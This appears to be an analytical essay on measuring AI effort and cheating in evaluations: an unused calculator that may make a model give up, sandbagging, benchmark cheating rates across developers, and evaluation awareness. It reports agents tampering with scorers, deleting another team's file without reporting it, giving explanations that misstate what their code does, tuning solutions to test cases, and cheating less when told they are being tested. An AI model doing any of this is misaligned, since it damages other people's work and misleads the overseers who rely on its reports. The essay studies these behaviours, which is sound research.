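Goodhart Labs hypothesizes that the model believes the task is infeasible without the shortcut. A calculator in the answer tool may suggest that the sums are meant to be done with one. A model that believes this but follows the instruction not to use aids has little reason to spend ten minutes on an attempt it expects to fail.

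A model that sandbags deliberately underperforms on a task it can do, or thinks it can do, for instance to seem less capable than it is. Goodhart Labs hypothesizes instead that the model has misjudged what it can do. Both can produce the same short run and the same wrong answer, so run times alone cannot distinguish them. Better information should help a model that has misjudged the task, but not one that is holding back, because it already has that information.

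Researchers could test the hypothesis by stating in the prompt that the sums are solvable without aids. They would run the model with and without the calculator, and in each case with and without the added sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the sentence should lengthen the runs with the calculator much more than the runs without it. If it lengthens both equally, it probably acts only as general encouragement. If it changes neither, the model may not be treating the sentence as true, or the hypothesis may be wrong. A simpler check would be to have the model estimate its chance of success before it starts, and compare the estimates with and without the calculator to see whether they are lower when it is there.

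Other explanations need their own controls. Describing a tool in the prompt can by itself lower a model's performance, as Paturi and colleagues found with irrelevant tools. Giving the answer tool an extra function that is useless for sums, such as converting text to capitals, would show how much of the effect comes from the longer description. The model may also recognise the calculator as bait and treat the exercise as a test of honesty, in which the answer to the sum hardly matters. In that case, telling it whether the sums are solvable should make little difference.

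### What an audit would miss

The model rarely used the calculator shortcut, so an audit that counts only the shortcuts a model takes would record almost no effect. An auditor would probably pass nearly every run as clean.

Shortcut dependence could also miss the effect, because it counts only the successes that disappear when researchers remove the shortcut. If the calculator makes the model give up, removing it should add successes. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 sums with an unused calculator present, and the same 30 plus another 15 without it. Its shortcut use and dependence are both zero, although the calculator's presence kept it from solving a third of the 45 sums it could otherwise solve.

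The Dreadnode study's figures give limits for genuine ability, from the number of clean passes up to that number plus the runs in which the model took a shortcut. In the same example, the model has 30 clean passes and takes no shortcuts, so both limits are 30, but it can solve 45. The limits fail here because the calculation assumes that a shortcut has no effect on runs in which the model doesn't use it.

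To detect the effect, researchers have to compare all the runs in which the shortcut was available with all the runs in which it was not, whether or not the model used it. Dropping the few runs in which the model used the calculator would isolate the unused shortcut, but it could also leave easier sums in one group than in the other, because the model may use the calculator mainly on the sums it finds hardest. Clinical researchers avoid the same mistake by analysing patients according to the treatment they were offered, including those who never took it.

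### Minutes, turns and cost

Time on task is a rough measure of effort. Unlike measures that cut the reasoning short, it needs no access to the model's reasoning. It can also reveal that a model gave up, which those measures are not designed to detect. But it includes time the model spends waiting for a tool or a busy server, so researchers who use it should alternate runs of the two conditions and also report the number of tokens.

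Different measures of effort can also disagree, so an evaluator who records only time can miss an effect. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, the agent also had to repair a planted bug in the training code of a small language model. The changed description raised the average number of turns from 4.8 to 5.7, but the median time stayed at 91 to 92 seconds, and every run found the same fix. On the task with graphics chips, both turns and time rose.

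A model may also take fewer minutes because it has found a quicker method, not because it is putting less effort into reaching a correct answer. But a quicker method can't easily explain a gap as large as 3.9 versus 12.3 minutes when the only change is a calculator that the model mostly doesn't use. Reading where the short runs end would settle the question, because a model that had found a quicker method would still finish the calculation.

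### The December 2026 cheating rates

The effect of unused shortcuts matters more as models take fewer shortcuts, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take few. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published by TechRadar on 6 December, reports that these models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Its figures come from Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company that had launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks, five days earlier.

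*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

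| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven lowest places for cheating. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok and Gemini were worse.

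The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0%, and a model that cheated in only one of five runs of that scenario would score 0.8%. Gemini's rate of 62.8% would require cheating in at least 16 scenarios, so a single scenario could not explain the gap between Gemini and those three models.

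These figures compare models from different developers and do not show that cheating has fallen over time. The headline of 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, translates roughly as "cheating rate on complex tasks drops sharply to below 5%", but the article gives rates only for current models. Comparing those rates with the 37.1% of passes that involved a shortcut in Kouremetis and colleagues' cybersecurity tests would not measure a fall either, because the models, the tasks and the definition of cheating all differ.

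The paper also includes a warning that small rates of cheating add up when agents go through thousands of checks a day. At 4.1%, a thousand checks would produce 41 cases of cheating. This assumes ordinary work offers as many chances to cheat as a test designed to look for cheating, which is unlikely.

The choice of scenarios can also change how models compare. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, for Goodhart Labs) reports average cheating rates on HoneyBench of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's rate was near zero in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for most of its cheating.

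Some of that cheating was easy to miss for anyone who read only the model's explanations, which described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. The difference changed what the solutions did. When peralice skimmed the flagged runs, the explanations seemed so honest that the grader looked faulty.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model may also cheat less because it detects that it is being tested. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

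Without the line, the newer model's rate was 23 points lower than the older model's. With the line, it was 46 points lower, so half of the improvement measured with the line depends on the model being told about the test. The findings, which peralice describes as very tentative, come from one artificial environment and only one added line, picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post.

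Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary task from TerminalBench 4.0, a benchmark for command-line agents. The task had known grading flaws. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test measured, and tuned its solution to the test cases. peralice provisionally thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable 5.2's advantage on HoneyBench is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

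Anthropic's tests suggest that awareness of this kind is common. In 43% of audit transcripts for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded from the model's internal states that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

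The direction also matters for the calculator experiment. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may avoid the calculator and also stop trying to do the sums, which would lower both its cheating rate and its measured ability. Researchers could find out whether this suspicion contributes to the early stopping by adding the line about a benchmark to both versions of the sums test and recording time, correct answers and calculator use.
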